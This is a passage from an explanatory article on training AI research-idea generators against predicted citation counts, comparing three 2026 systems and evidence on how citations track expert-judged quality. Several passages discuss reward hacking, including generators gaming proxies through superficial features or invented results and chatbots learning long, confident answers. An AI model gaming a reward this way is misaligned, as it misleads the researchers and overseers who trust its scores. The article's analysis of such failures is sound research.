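# Citation counts as a reward signal for scientific idea generators

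## Citations, and why idea generators are trained on them

A scientific paper ends with a list of the earlier works it refers to. Each entry is a citation, and a paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it, up to a stated date. Hiring committees and funding bodies have used these counts for decades as a rough gauge of how much research has mattered. In 2026 several research groups trained language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to propose research ideas, and rewarded the ideas that a second model predicted would receive many citations. These idea generators usually write a title and abstract, or a short project description.

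These groups faced the problem of slow feedback. A generator can produce thousands of proposals, but improving it requires telling the good ones from the bad. In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or software tests can do that within seconds. A research idea has no such test, so someone must run the study, publish it and wait. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that readers can often judge an idea's novelty or clarity on the spot, while its uptake by other researchers may take years to show.

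The obvious way to score an idea is to ask a human or model judge directly, but presentation can sway both. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), human experts chose between pairs of complete proposals, and when the two competing systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53 to 59% of comparisons. That is only slightly above chance, and some of the longer proposals may simply have been more specific. Model judges are more worrying. *HindSight* (2026) checked generated ideas against research published later and found that model judges favoured ambitious, broadly framed ideas that seldom matched any of it, although an idea too original for anyone to have pursued would also fail to match. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which keeps an idea's problem, mechanism and contributions fixed, changes only features such as length and confidence of tone,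 and counts any systematic shift in the judge's score as bias. A generator trained on the scores of a judge with that bias could improve its score without improving its ideas.

Published papers already have a measurable outcome in their citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 training comparisons from 2.1 million papers and their citation counts, without paying anyone to grade ideas. How useful those comparisons are depends on what citations measure.

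### Why authors cite

Researchers writing a paper on battery chemistry might cite one article because they used its recipe, three more to support an opening sentence about why batteries matter, a famous one to reassure reviewers, one because they dispute its result, and one that they cite in everything they write. Each citation adds one to the cited article's count, whatever the reason for it.

Sociologists have offered two classic accounts of why researchers cite. In the review *Citation Analysis*, Nicolaisen traces one of them, the normative account, to the American sociologist Robert Merton. On this view, researchers give their results away by publishing them and receive recognition in return. A citation acknowledges an intellectual debt, and training and peer review ensure that most authors acknowledge theirs. If that is right, a paper's citation count is close to the number of later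 papers that owe something to it.

Social constructivists see citation as a tool of persuasion, which authors use to make their own claims harder to attack. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that they may cite respected papers "to shine in their reflected glory", however loose the connection. On this account, a citation count measures, at least in part, how useful a paper is to other authors trying to persuade their readers.

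Neither account fully fits the evidence. The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics and worked out which earlier works had plainly influenced them. According to Nicolaisen, covering those influences properly would have taken at least 719 references, but the papers contained 216, which suggests that authors often don't cite work that influenced them. The cruder form of the persuasion theory, that authors cite mainly to borrow authority, also fits poorly. If it were true, authors with room for only a few references should keep the famous ones. But Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield found that shorter reference lists had a smaller share of authoritative works in all four fields they examined. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 later studies and concluded that authors cite for many scientific and non-scientific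 reasons, and that only a small percentage of citations mark an important influence.

The most direct evidence comes from asking authors about their own citations. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors how much 17,154 of their references had influenced the research choices in a paper. For 54% of the references, the answer was "minor" or "very minor", which could mean no more than an added sentence in the discussion. The estimated chance that a reference had influenced a core part of the work, or more, was 6% for a paper with one citation, 16% for one with 1,000 and 21% for one with 10,000. These are self-reports, and Nicolaisen objects that authors are often partly unaware of why they cite a work. Still, the survey suggests that about half of all citations reflect little influence, and that influential citations are more common among highly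 cited papers.

### A few papers take most of the citations

Citations are very unequally distributed. Take ten invented papers:

| Paper | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 35 |
| Logarithm of (1 + citations) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Share of papers with fewer citations | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

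The ten papers have 70 citations in total, an average of 7, but seven of them fall below that average. The median (the midpoint of the ordered list) is 2.5. Paper J alone has half of the citations.

Real data look much like this. The 1,046 papers in *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, have a median of 2 citations and a mean of 6.5, and the top 1% hold 27% of the total. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, analysed nearly three million journal articles. Among those from 2010, the most-cited tenth received almost half of all citations, ranging from 41% in agricultural sciences to 69% in the humanities. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports even greater inequality among preprints, the versions that authors post online before a journal accepts them. This matters for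 idea generators because Tong and colleagues took their papers from arXiv, a preprint server.

Skew causes problems when a model is trained on raw citation counts. Suppose a model predicts 7 citations for every paper in the table, and its trainers score it with the usual sum of squared errors. Paper J then accounts for three quarters of the total, so training would mainly fit the model to that one outlier and teach it little about the other nine papers.

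Taking logarithms shrinks the gaps between high citation counts. Adding 1 to each count first is necessary because zero has no logarithm. On the scale in the table's third row, going from 0 citations to 1 is as big a step as going from 35 to 71. *More Precise Methods for National Research Citation Impact Comparisons* (2015) notes that citation counts transformed this way roughly follow a bell curve. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which for these ten papers is 3.3. If paper J had received 350 citations, the ordinary average would rise from 7 to 38.5, but the geometric mean would rise only to 4.4.

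Ranks go further and discard the size of the gaps. Paper J ranks above nine papers in ten whether it has 35 citations or 350. *How to analyse percentile impact data meaningfully in bibliometrics* (2012) recommends ranks of this kind, calculated among papers of the same subject, year and document type, because a few highly cited papers can otherwise dominate the statistics. Partly for the same reason, Kale and colleagues sort papers into five ordered classes. The drawback is that a solid success and a paper that transforms its field can end up with the same label.

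### Quality, truth and impact

Even a perfectly clean citation count would measure only one of the things people mean by good research. *Quality* is what expert readers judge. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, break it into rigour, originality and significance. *Truth* is whether a paper's main claim is correct, which in practice others test by trying to replicate or refute it. Citations imperfectly record *impact*, which is how much later work uses the paper.

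Thelwall and Yang note that a study that disproves earlier ones and ends a line of enquiry can have value that its citations don't reflect. Suppose a small trial reports that a supplement improves memory, and two hundred papers follow it up. A large, careful trial then shows that the supplement does nothing, so researchers drop the subject and the careful trial collects only a dozen citations. A reward based on citations would favour the idea for the small trial, even though the large trial was better and its finding was true.

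### Noise and bias

Some of the error in citation counts is random. An author may happen to read one paper and miss another that would have served equally well, or cite a paper for something it does not say. Most studies of citation accuracy find mistakes in 10 to 20% of citations. Other error is systematic. Medical researchers, for example, cite studies with statistically significant results more than comparable studies without them. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) call the random error *noise* and the systematic error *bias*.

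Having more potential citers makes luck matter less in citation counts, but it doesn't remove the effect of a catchy title. Suppose 400 researchers might cite a paper, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so. The paper will receive 20 citations on average, but luck typically moves the total by about four in either direction. If a second paper of equal merit has a catchier title that raises each researcher's chance to 6%, it will average 24 citations, and luck could easily hide the difference in any single comparison. With 40,000 potential citers, the averages become 2,000 and 2,400, while luck typically moves each total by only about 45, so the effect of the title is clear.

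Bornmann and Leibel illustrate the benefit of crowds with Francis Galton's report of a livestock show where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. They add that a crowd does well only if its members judge independently, but researchers can see how often others have already cited a paper.

When a model learns from hundreds of thousands of papers, luck in their citation counts mostly makes its predictions less certain, because luck has no pattern in the text of an abstract. But the model can learn a bias that shows in the text, such as a preference for fashionable topics, as readily as it learns merit.

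### Reward models, reinforcement learning and Goodhart's law

A *reward model* scores another model's output. Developers first built reward models for chatbots. People compared pairs of answers, and the reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. It could then grade millions of answers, too many for people to read. For idea generators, the training examples are papers and their citations. The trained reward model reads the text of an idea and estimates how well it would do in citations. These estimates are called *predicted citations*, as distinct from the citations a paper has received.

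*Reinforcement learning* uses these scores to train the generator. The generator writes several ideas in response to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes ideas like the high-scoring ones more likely and ideas like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Because the generator learns from its own attempts instead of imitating texts that people wrote, its ideas can drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers often slow the drift by adding a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

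*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its builders want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes along with real quality early in training, but continued optimisation produces unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which optimising hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance by a better standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots that learned to give long, confident-sounding answers that scored well without being more helpful. Citations were already a target before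 reward models were trained on them, because researchers' careers depend on their counts, so the reward model learns from the choices of people who had their own reasons to pursue citations.

### What speaks for citations

The case for using citations anyway is strong. Expert grades take money and time, while databases already hold citation counts for millions of papers across every science. Citations also come from many readers, and a panel of three reviewers may share a blind spot that a few hundred citing researchers do not. Defenders of citation analysis have long conceded that single reference lists are unreliable, but argued that the errors largely cancel out over many lists. The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues gives them some support. It found more influence per citation in highly cited papers, so citation counts understate how much more influence these papers have than less cited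 ones. The argument is weaker when citing researchers share a bias, and weaker still for any single paper, whose count depends a lot on luck.

Citations also have an advantage over instant judges, because an idea generator cannot change how many researchers cited a paper from 2015, whereas a model judge may be vulnerable to the same stylistic tricks that the generator is learning. But this advantage applies only to the papers the reward model learned from. A newly generated idea has no citations, so its score during training comes entirely from the reward model's prediction.

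## How citation counts are turned into a training reward

To train on predicted citations, developers have to use the citation counts of existing papers to score new ideas that nobody has cited. Three systems from 2026 do this differently. Tong and colleagues trained a model to pick the more cited of two papers, and Kale and colleagues trained one to sort ideas into citation classes. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, trained a small network to estimate citations and used it to choose among finished ideas, without retraining the generator.

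### Pairs of papers and a tournament of ideas

In a paper posted in March 2026, Tong and colleagues paired arXiv papers from the same subcategory, such as computer vision or number theory, with similar publication dates. They treated the paper with more citations in each pair as the preferred one. They matched papers this way because a paper from 2005 has had almost two decades longer to collect citations than one from 2024, and researchers in some subjects cite far more than in others.

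A pair of papers entered the training set only if their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Counts of 20 and 12 pass because the gap of 8 is 40% of 20, but counts of 30 and 22 fail because the same gap is only 27% of 30. The 30% rule is the stricter one only when the higher count is above 26. The filter removes pairs in which luck could easily have decided the order. Because of the 8-citation minimum, a paper with seven or fewer citations can appear only as the loser. The label records which paper has more citations but not the size of the gap, so 20 against 12 and 2,000 against 12 produce the same training example.

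Of the 720,341 pairs, 598,426 (83%) come from physics, 10% from computer science, 4% from mathematics, and 2% from a mixed group that includes statistics, economics and quantitative biology. The matching rule compares physics papers only with other physics papers, but the model is still trained on about eight physics pairs for every computer science pair.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total citations it can expect over all future years. That total is infinite for any paper that keeps being cited at a steady rate, so it can't be used to rank two such papers. They instead compare the running difference in expected citations. If paper A can expect five citations a year for ever and paper B three, A's lead after *N* years is 2*N*, which keeps growing, so A ranks higher. The training labels only approximate this, because they use citations received by about the end of 2025.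 That covers about thirty years for a pair of papers from 1995, but only one or two for a pair from 2024.

The reward model, Scientific Judge, starts as an ordinary open-weight language model. Its main versions have 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The prompt contains the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, and the model has to pick the one with more citations. It writes out its reasoning and ends with A or B.

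Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question eight times, and each answer earns 1 if its final letter is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer ends up with +0.58 and each wrong one with −1.73. Training then favours the answers with positive values. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A limit on the size of each update and the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes gradual.

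The judge's reasoning affects the reward only through the final letter it gives. In one published case, the judge favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on synthetic training data, arguing that optimisation algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change quickly. The answer was correct, but that doesn't show that researchers cited the paper for this reason.

After finishing the judge, the group trained the generator, Scientific Thinker, on prompts made from 4,000 highly cited papers that appeared between January and July 2025. Each prompt gives one paper's title and abstract and asks for a follow-up idea with high academic value and potential impact, written as a new title and abstract. The generator writes eight ideas per prompt.

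Since none of the eight has any citations, the judge compares them with each other. Every idea meets every other idea, which makes 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 comparisons, and an idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. An idea that wins five earns 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then normalises the rewards within the group, as it did for the judge's answers. The average is always 0.5, because 28 wins spread over eight ideas come to 3.5 wins out of 7. If the judge ranks the eight ideas cleanly from best to worst, the figures are:

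| Comparisons won | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| After normalising | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

This reward depends only on how an idea compares with the others in its batch, so eight weak ideas receive the same set of rewards as eight strong ones. Training therefore reinforces whichever of the generator's habits the judge rates higher, but gives no signal that a whole batch was poor.

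The tournament offers some protection against the judge's random errors, but not against its biases. If the judge picked the better idea 70% of the time and its errors were independent, the best of the eight ideas would still win about five of its seven comparisons. If the judge overrates abstracts that mention a fashionable method, an idea that mentions it gains an advantage in all seven.

The judge learned from real, dated papers, but in the tournament it reads undated, invented abstracts and is told to suppose that both appeared at the same time. Tong and colleagues also used their 4-billion-parameter judge instead of the more accurate 30-billion one. They say little about the choice, but a plausible reason is that the smaller model needs less compute, since one pass through 4,000 prompts takes 112,000 written judgements. The penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point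 has a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.03 when they trained the judge, so the generator had more freedom to move away from it.

### Five classes of citations per year

In September 2026, Kale and colleagues criticized this design because a label that records only the winner discards most of the information in citation counts, and because a model that compares unrelated papers can succeed by using topic popularity or the way an abstract phrases its results. They instead give each paper its own label and show the reward model the research goal together with the idea.

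They began with 1.1 million open-access papers from 2010 to 2024 in computer science and neighbouring fields, and removed some 32,000 reviews and surveys, which summarise earlier work and propose little of their own. They then took each paper's citation count on 10 March 2026, divided it by the paper's age in years, and sorted the result into classes with fixed boundaries:

| Class | Citations per year | Label | Reward |
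|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | up to 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | above 0.32, below 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to below 15 | 2 | 2.50 |
| High | 15 to below 40 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 4 | 5.00 |

A six-year-old paper with 90 citations averages 15 a year, the minimum for the High class (label 3). With 89 citations it would be Medium, and with 239 it would still be High. Five classes keep more information about citation counts than a win-or-loss label does, but a difference of one citation can still move a paper a whole class.

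Dividing citations by age ignores when they arrived. A twelve-year-old paper that collected 180 citations in its first three years and none since has the same 15 a year as one that collected 180 steadily over all twelve. The class boundaries are also the same for all of computer science, so a subfield with few researchers and short reference lists will have fewer papers in the upper classes, whatever their merit.

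Papers with 40 citations a year are rare, so a model trained on a random sample could score well while almost never predicting them. Kale and colleagues avoided this by drawing about 100,000 papers in nearly equal numbers from each class and across publication years. The top class makes up 17% of the reward model's training set. This balance helps the model learn what distinguishes highly cited papers, but it changes what a prediction means. A reward of 5 indicates that an idea resembles the top class more than the others in a balanced collection. It does not mean that the idea would probably receive 40 citations a year if published, because far more published papers fall into the lower classes.

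The group trained the reward model on one half of the sample and the generator on the other. Otherwise the reward model might have scored the generator's ideas by matching them to papers it had memorized.

A language model then converted each paper into a research goal of about 100 words and an idea description of about 200. It was told to leave out results, comparisons with earlier methods and claims of improvement. Reported results, such as a halved error rate, probably do predict citations, but a generator that has run no experiment could make them up to raise its reward. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on abstracts as published, results included, so a generator could raise its score this way.

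Accounting for research goals helps less than it may seem to, because each paper yields only one goal and one idea. The training data therefore never include two ideas for the same goal with different citation records. The reward model has to learn from papers with different goals how to compare a generator's ideas for the same goal. The group also built simple comparison models that use only word frequencies, and their results suggest how much the goal matters by itself. The best of them put 34.5% of papers in the right class from the goal alone, 35.6% from the idea alone, and 36.2% from both, compared with about 20% for guessing. Adding the idea to the goal therefore improved these models' accuracy by less than two percentage points. The group does not report the same test for its main reward model, which may extract more from the idea.

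That reward model is an 8-billion-parameter language model with a special output layer for ordered classes. The layer answers a chain of yes-or-no questions: is this paper above Very low? If so, is it above Low? If so, above Medium? And if so, above High? Suppose the answers for some idea are 95%, 90%, 70% and 40%. Multiplying along the chain gives the chance of being above each boundary: 95%, then 86%, 60% and 24%. Three of these exceed one half, so the predicted label is 3. A simple formula turns the label into a reward:

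reward = label ÷ 4 × 5

Label 3 gives 3.75. The formula uses the predicted class, not the underlying probabilities, so an idea that barely qualifies as High gets the same reward as one that just misses Very high.

The generator, also an 8-billion-parameter model, first learned to reproduce the real idea descriptions when given the matching goals, which taught it the form of a research idea. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it wrote four ideas for each goal, and the reward model scored each one separately. If the four rewards are 5, 3.75, 3.75 and 2.5, their average is 3.75 and their standard deviation is 0.88, so normalising within the group gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

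Normalising cancels the scale, so a maximum reward of 5 has the same effect here as a maximum of 1 or 100. The generator learns nothing from a goal if all four ideas fall into the same class and earn, for example, 3.75 each. This probably happens often when one model answers the same question four times. The tournament in Tong and colleagues' system has the opposite weakness, because it ranks eight ideas even when the differences between them are meaningless.

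### Picking the best of 32 candidates

For their June 2026 paper, Li and Jacobson collected almost every paper on arXiv, nearly three million, and the citations between them. They did not count citations from outside arXiv, so a paper cited heavily in medical journals would appear little cited in their data. For each paper, they counted the citations received within one, two, three, four and five years of publication, then added 1 to each count and took the logarithm. Fixed citation windows make papers of different ages comparable without dividing by age or pairing each paper with a similar one.

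Li and Jacobson also trained a second version of the predictor on PageRank, the measure that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. PageRank models a reader who moves between papers, usually by following a reference and occasionally by jumping to a random paper. A paper's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it, so a citation from a much-cited paper counts for more than one from an obscure paper. Shares shrink as arXiv grows because the same total is spread over more papers, so Li and Jacobson multiplied each share by the number of papers before taking the logarithm. A paper that the reader visits five times as often as average scores 1.6.

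Tong and colleagues paired papers within subcategories, but Li and Jacobson did not adjust for subject. They argue that the field labels in their database were too coarse and often wrong for interdisciplinary work, and they expected the predictor to infer the field from the text. If it does, it will also learn that papers in heavily citing fields score higher, so using that score to select across fields would favour those fields.

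The predictor needs much less computation than the other two. An existing embedding model converts the title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects their meaning. A small neural network takes these numbers and the publication date and produces an estimate for each of the five windows. A paper from early 2024 helps train only the one-year and two-year estimates, because its longer windows had not yet closed when data collection ended in April 2026. Training takes about five minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas Tong and colleagues used 128 processors for their 30-billion-parameter judge.

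To produce an idea, the system picks two papers from the same field. One dates from 2016 to 2021 and is in the top 1% of its field by PageRank. The other is from 2026, and the predictor places it in the top 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, then writes a title and abstract for a new paper that draws on both. The system collects 32 such candidates, scores them all as if they had appeared on 10 April 2026, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Li and Jacobson don't specify whether the system makes this choice by citation score or PageRank score.

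This procedure does not change Claude Haiku 4.5, which limits how much the predictor can shift the output. On average, the best of 32 candidates is at about the 97th percentile of what the generator normally writes. An idea that the generator writes only once in a thousand attempts has a 3% chance of appearing in a batch of 32. Reinforcement learning can reward that idea each time it appears, until it becomes the generator's usual output.

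Using 32 candidates is a compromise for the same reason. Li and Jacobson argue that selecting from too few gains little over taking the first attempt, while with too many, the winner is likely to be a text that scores high because of superficial features of its embedding. Earlier experiments with reward models showed the same danger in training for too long.

### How well the models predict citations

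Tong and colleagues tested their judges on 1,000 held-out pairs of arXiv papers. They required a larger citation gap between the two papers than in training. The gap had to be at least 32 citations and at least half of the higher count, so a pair with 40 and 30 citations is excluded, while a pair with 64 and 32 just qualifies.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so each pair went to the judge twice, with the order of the papers swapped. The judge scored a point only if it chose the right paper both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25% on average, and always answering A scores zero. The smallest untrained model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% because it tended to choose the same letter both times.

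The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. Chance could easily produce that difference of 11 pairs in 1,000, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. Training had a much clearer effect, raising the same 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7% and the 4-billion-parameter model that later supplied the generator's reward from 58.1% to 77.3%. A pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so the share of single answers that were right is higher than these figures. For the 30-billion-parameter judge, it is between 82.7% and 91.4%, depending on how many of the failed pairs it got right in one order.

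A language model may already have read about famous papers, and a judge that relies on remembering which papers became famous would be useless for new ideas. Tong and colleagues checked for this with 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than anything in the judge's own training set. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 83.1% overall and 81.4% on the 194 pairs that appeared after the underlying model's release, which that model could not have read. This is good evidence that the judge can predict citations from text without remembering the papers, but only for early citations, since the counts date from July 2026.

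The group also trained judges on computer science pairs alone. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.7% on computer science, barely below the 83.5% of the judge trained on all fields. On physics it scored only 70.9%, against 81.2% for the all-field judge. What the all-field judge learned from its 598,426 physics pairs seems mostly specific to physics.

Kale and colleagues' reward model put 48.0% of 7,496 test papers in the correct class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. It was within one class for 90.6% of the papers, but there are so few classes that a model that always answered Medium would be within one class for 62%. The reward model's average error was about half a class at the two ends of the scale and larger in the middle.

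Li and Jacobson evaluate their predictors with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted ranking with the true one. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. If a model ranks five papers correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the correlation is 0.8. Their citation predictor reached 0.62 for five-year citations of papers from early 2021, using only data available at the time. The PageRank version reached 0.47. Li and Jacobson attribute the gap to the fact that PageRank depends on how important the citing papers later become, which is hard to predict from a new paper's text.

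They also compared their network with general-purpose language models on 62,555 papers from early 2024. For two-year citations, the network had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The 5% of papers that the network ranked highest accounted for 37% of the measured citation impact, compared with 23% for GPT-4o's top 5%. Picking out likely successes is closer to what a reward model must do than ordering the many papers that receive almost no citations.

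Other groups have built citation predictors without attaching them to a generator. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) forecast how many citations AI papers would receive in their first 12 months. Its best system, which also used the authors' publication records and the papers' most influential references, reached a rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.46 from title and abstract alone. That system's forecasts were off by an average of 4.3 citations, while the average paper received fewer than six.

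*ForeCite* (Hull and Bihlo, 2025) reports the highest correlation, 0.83. Its models used the full text of biomedical articles published between 2000 and 2024 to predict their average citations per month.

The most recent predictor, from *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026), combines a paper's text with its references, authors and journal or conference. Its error is measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over forecasts for one to five years. For papers from the same years as the training data, the error was 0.71, so forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of about two. For later papers it rose to 0.79, a factor of 2.2, so a paper that ended up with 19 citations could easily have had a forecast of 8 or 43.

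| Predictor | What it predicts | What it reads | Test papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | The more cited of two papers | Titles, abstracts, dates | 1,000 arXiv pairs with wide gaps | 82.7% right in both orders |
| Kale and colleagues | One of five classes of citations per year | Goal and idea, without results | Computer science papers in balanced classes | 48.0% exactly right |
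| Li and Jacobson | Citations in five years | Title, abstract, date | arXiv papers from early 2021 | Rank correlation 0.62 |
| Ajith and colleagues | Citations in 12 months | Text, references, author records | AI papers from October 2024 on | Rank correlation 0.53 |
| Hull and Bihlo | Average citations per month | Full text | Random tenth of biomedical papers, 2000–2024 | Rank correlation 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | Citations in one to five years | Text, references, authors, journal | Papers from 2018–2020 | Typical miss by a factor of 2.2 |

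The scores in the last column can't be ranked directly, partly because the tests use different units. A rank correlation can be converted into a share of correctly ordered pairs if we assume that predictions and logarithms of citations both follow bell curves. On that assumption, 0.53 corresponds to ordering about 68% of random pairs correctly, 0.62 to about 72%, and 0.83 to about 82%. But random pairs include many near-ties, which nobody could order reliably, and Tong and colleagues removed those from their test. This made their test easier, but their judge also had to be right twice, which made it harder. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

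The forecasts also use different citation windows. Li and Jacobson found that their correlations rose steadily as the window lengthened from one year to five. They attribute this to noise in early counts, when a few chance citations can reorder many papers. A 12-month forecast like Ajith and colleagues' is therefore likely to show a lower correlation than a five-year forecast, even if the two models are equally good.

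How each group chose its test papers matters at least as much. Hull and Bihlo set aside a random tenth of their articles, so in their main test the model may predict the citations of a 2015 article after training on thousands of others from 2014, 2015 and 2016. An idea generator's reward model always has to score ideas newer than its training data. When Hull and Bihlo trained a smaller model only on articles from before 2023 and tested it on later ones, its Pearson correlation, which compares values rather than ranks, fell from 0.71 to 0.51 by mid-2025. Some of that fall may come from noisier counts for very new articles. The spread of citation counts in the test set also affects the score. In Kale and colleagues' balanced sample, papers with 40 citations a year are as common as ordinary ones, and a test full of extremes gives a higher rank correlation than one in which most papers have a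 handful of citations.

Finally, some predictors depend on information that a generated idea doesn't have, such as a journal, an author's track record, results, or full text. The more accurate systems that use this information cannot score a bare idea, at least in their current form. Among the text-only figures, 0.46 for 12 months and 0.62 for five years are probably the better guide to the signal available to a reward model.

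Even those figures come from comparisons between real papers, which differ in topic, method and ambition. Eight ideas that one generator writes for the same prompt are likely to be much more alike. Tong and colleagues came closer to this case by testing judges on 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, as measured by embeddings, and training still improved the judges by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points over the untrained models. But the two papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations, and a generator's eight ideas may not differ by that much. Measuring the judge's accuracy on those ideas would require researchers to carry them out, publish the results and wait for citations.

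## How closely citations follow expert judgements of quality

Even a reward model that predicted citations perfectly would be a poor guide to quality if researchers cited good and bad papers about equally often. Testing whether they do requires many papers with both citation counts and careful expert grades, and the United Kingdom has the largest collection. Every few years, British universities submit selected work to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that guides the allocation of about £2 billion of research funding a year. Expert panels grade each piece for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (recognised nationally) to four (world-leading).

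### Single papers

The REF publishes results for departments and destroys the grades of individual papers. In 2022, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues received a provisional set of the latest grades before the REF destroyed them. Their paper, *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2023), compares the grades of 87,739 journal articles in 34 fields with the articles' citations. They took the logarithm of each citation count and divided it by the average for the article's field and year.

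Better-graded articles tended to have more citations in every field, but the strength of the link varied widely. The rank correlation was 0.57 in Chemistry, 0.35 in Mathematical Sciences and 0.02 in the lowest field. Correlations were highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, lower in the social sciences and engineering, and lowest in the arts and humanities. Some of the lowest figures are very uncertain, since Classics had only 70 articles and Theology 124.

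On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, and ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.57 means the more cited of two chemistry articles is the better one about 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.35 gives 62%, and a coin toss would give 50%. A reward model does worse than actual citation counts because it has to predict them first. Li and Jacobson's predictor had a correlation of 0.62 with five-year citations. If its scores were related to quality only through citations, they would correlate with the chemistry panel's grades at about 0.62 × 0.57 = 0.35. The true figure could be higher if the part of citations it fails to predict is mostly luck.

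Thelwall and colleagues suggest three reasons why fields differ. Scholars in the humanities have less need to build directly on one another's results, so a citation there is a weaker sign of use. They also publish many books, which citation databases often leave out. And some REF fields mix subjects in which citations track quality with subjects in which they don't. Even in the sciences, the correlation depends on how researchers define a field. For Chemistry it fell from 0.57 to about 0.4 when the team regrouped the articles by the subject labels of two commercial databases. Most of Tong and colleagues' training pairs come from physics, where this evidence suggests citations are a better guide to quality than in many other fields.

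Average grades rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of citations. An increase from 10 citations to 20 is therefore associated with about the same rise in average grade as an increase from 100 to 200, which supports the use of logarithms in training. Thelwall and colleagues found no field in which all of the 25 most cited articles had four stars, although seven fields came close. Training pushes a generator towards very high citation counts, but in most fields an extremely highly cited article probably fell short of four stars.

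The correlations may be stronger across all published research than in the REF. Universities submit what they consider their best work, and 84% of the articles in the original set received three or four stars. Such a narrow range of grades usually weakens a correlation. But 11 of the 34 panels allowed assessors to consult citation data when they disagreed, which would pull the grades towards the citations and raise the correlations.

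An analysis of the previous round, in 2014, found similar results. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which helped to run the REF, had access to the individual grades. Its report *The Metric Tide* (2015) compared the grades of 149,670 pieces of work with 15 indicators, including citations, downloads and tweets. No indicator's correlation with the grades reached 0.4 across all fields. For raw citation counts, the correlation was 0.38 for papers from 2008 but only 0.15 for papers from 2013, which had had little time to be cited. Thelwall and colleagues found that extending the citation window from two years to five made little difference, so the problem seems to affect mainly very recent papers. Tong and colleagues' newest training pairs are therefore probably their weakest evidence of quality.

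HEFCE also tested whether citations could identify the best work. About 24% of the 2008 papers had four stars, compared with 51% of those with at least 41 citations. Half of the four-star papers had fewer than 41 citations.

### Whole departments

Researchers who compared departments instead of single papers found much closer agreement. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, Traag and Waltman (2018) calculated the share of each department's work rated four stars in the 2014 round and the share of its papers among the most cited 10% for their field and year.

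| Field | Single papers from 2008 (HEFCE) | Departments (Traag and Waltman) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.68 | above 0.8 |
| Chemistry | 0.61 | above 0.8 |
| Physics | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Economics | 0.33 | above 0.8 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.29 | 0.39 |

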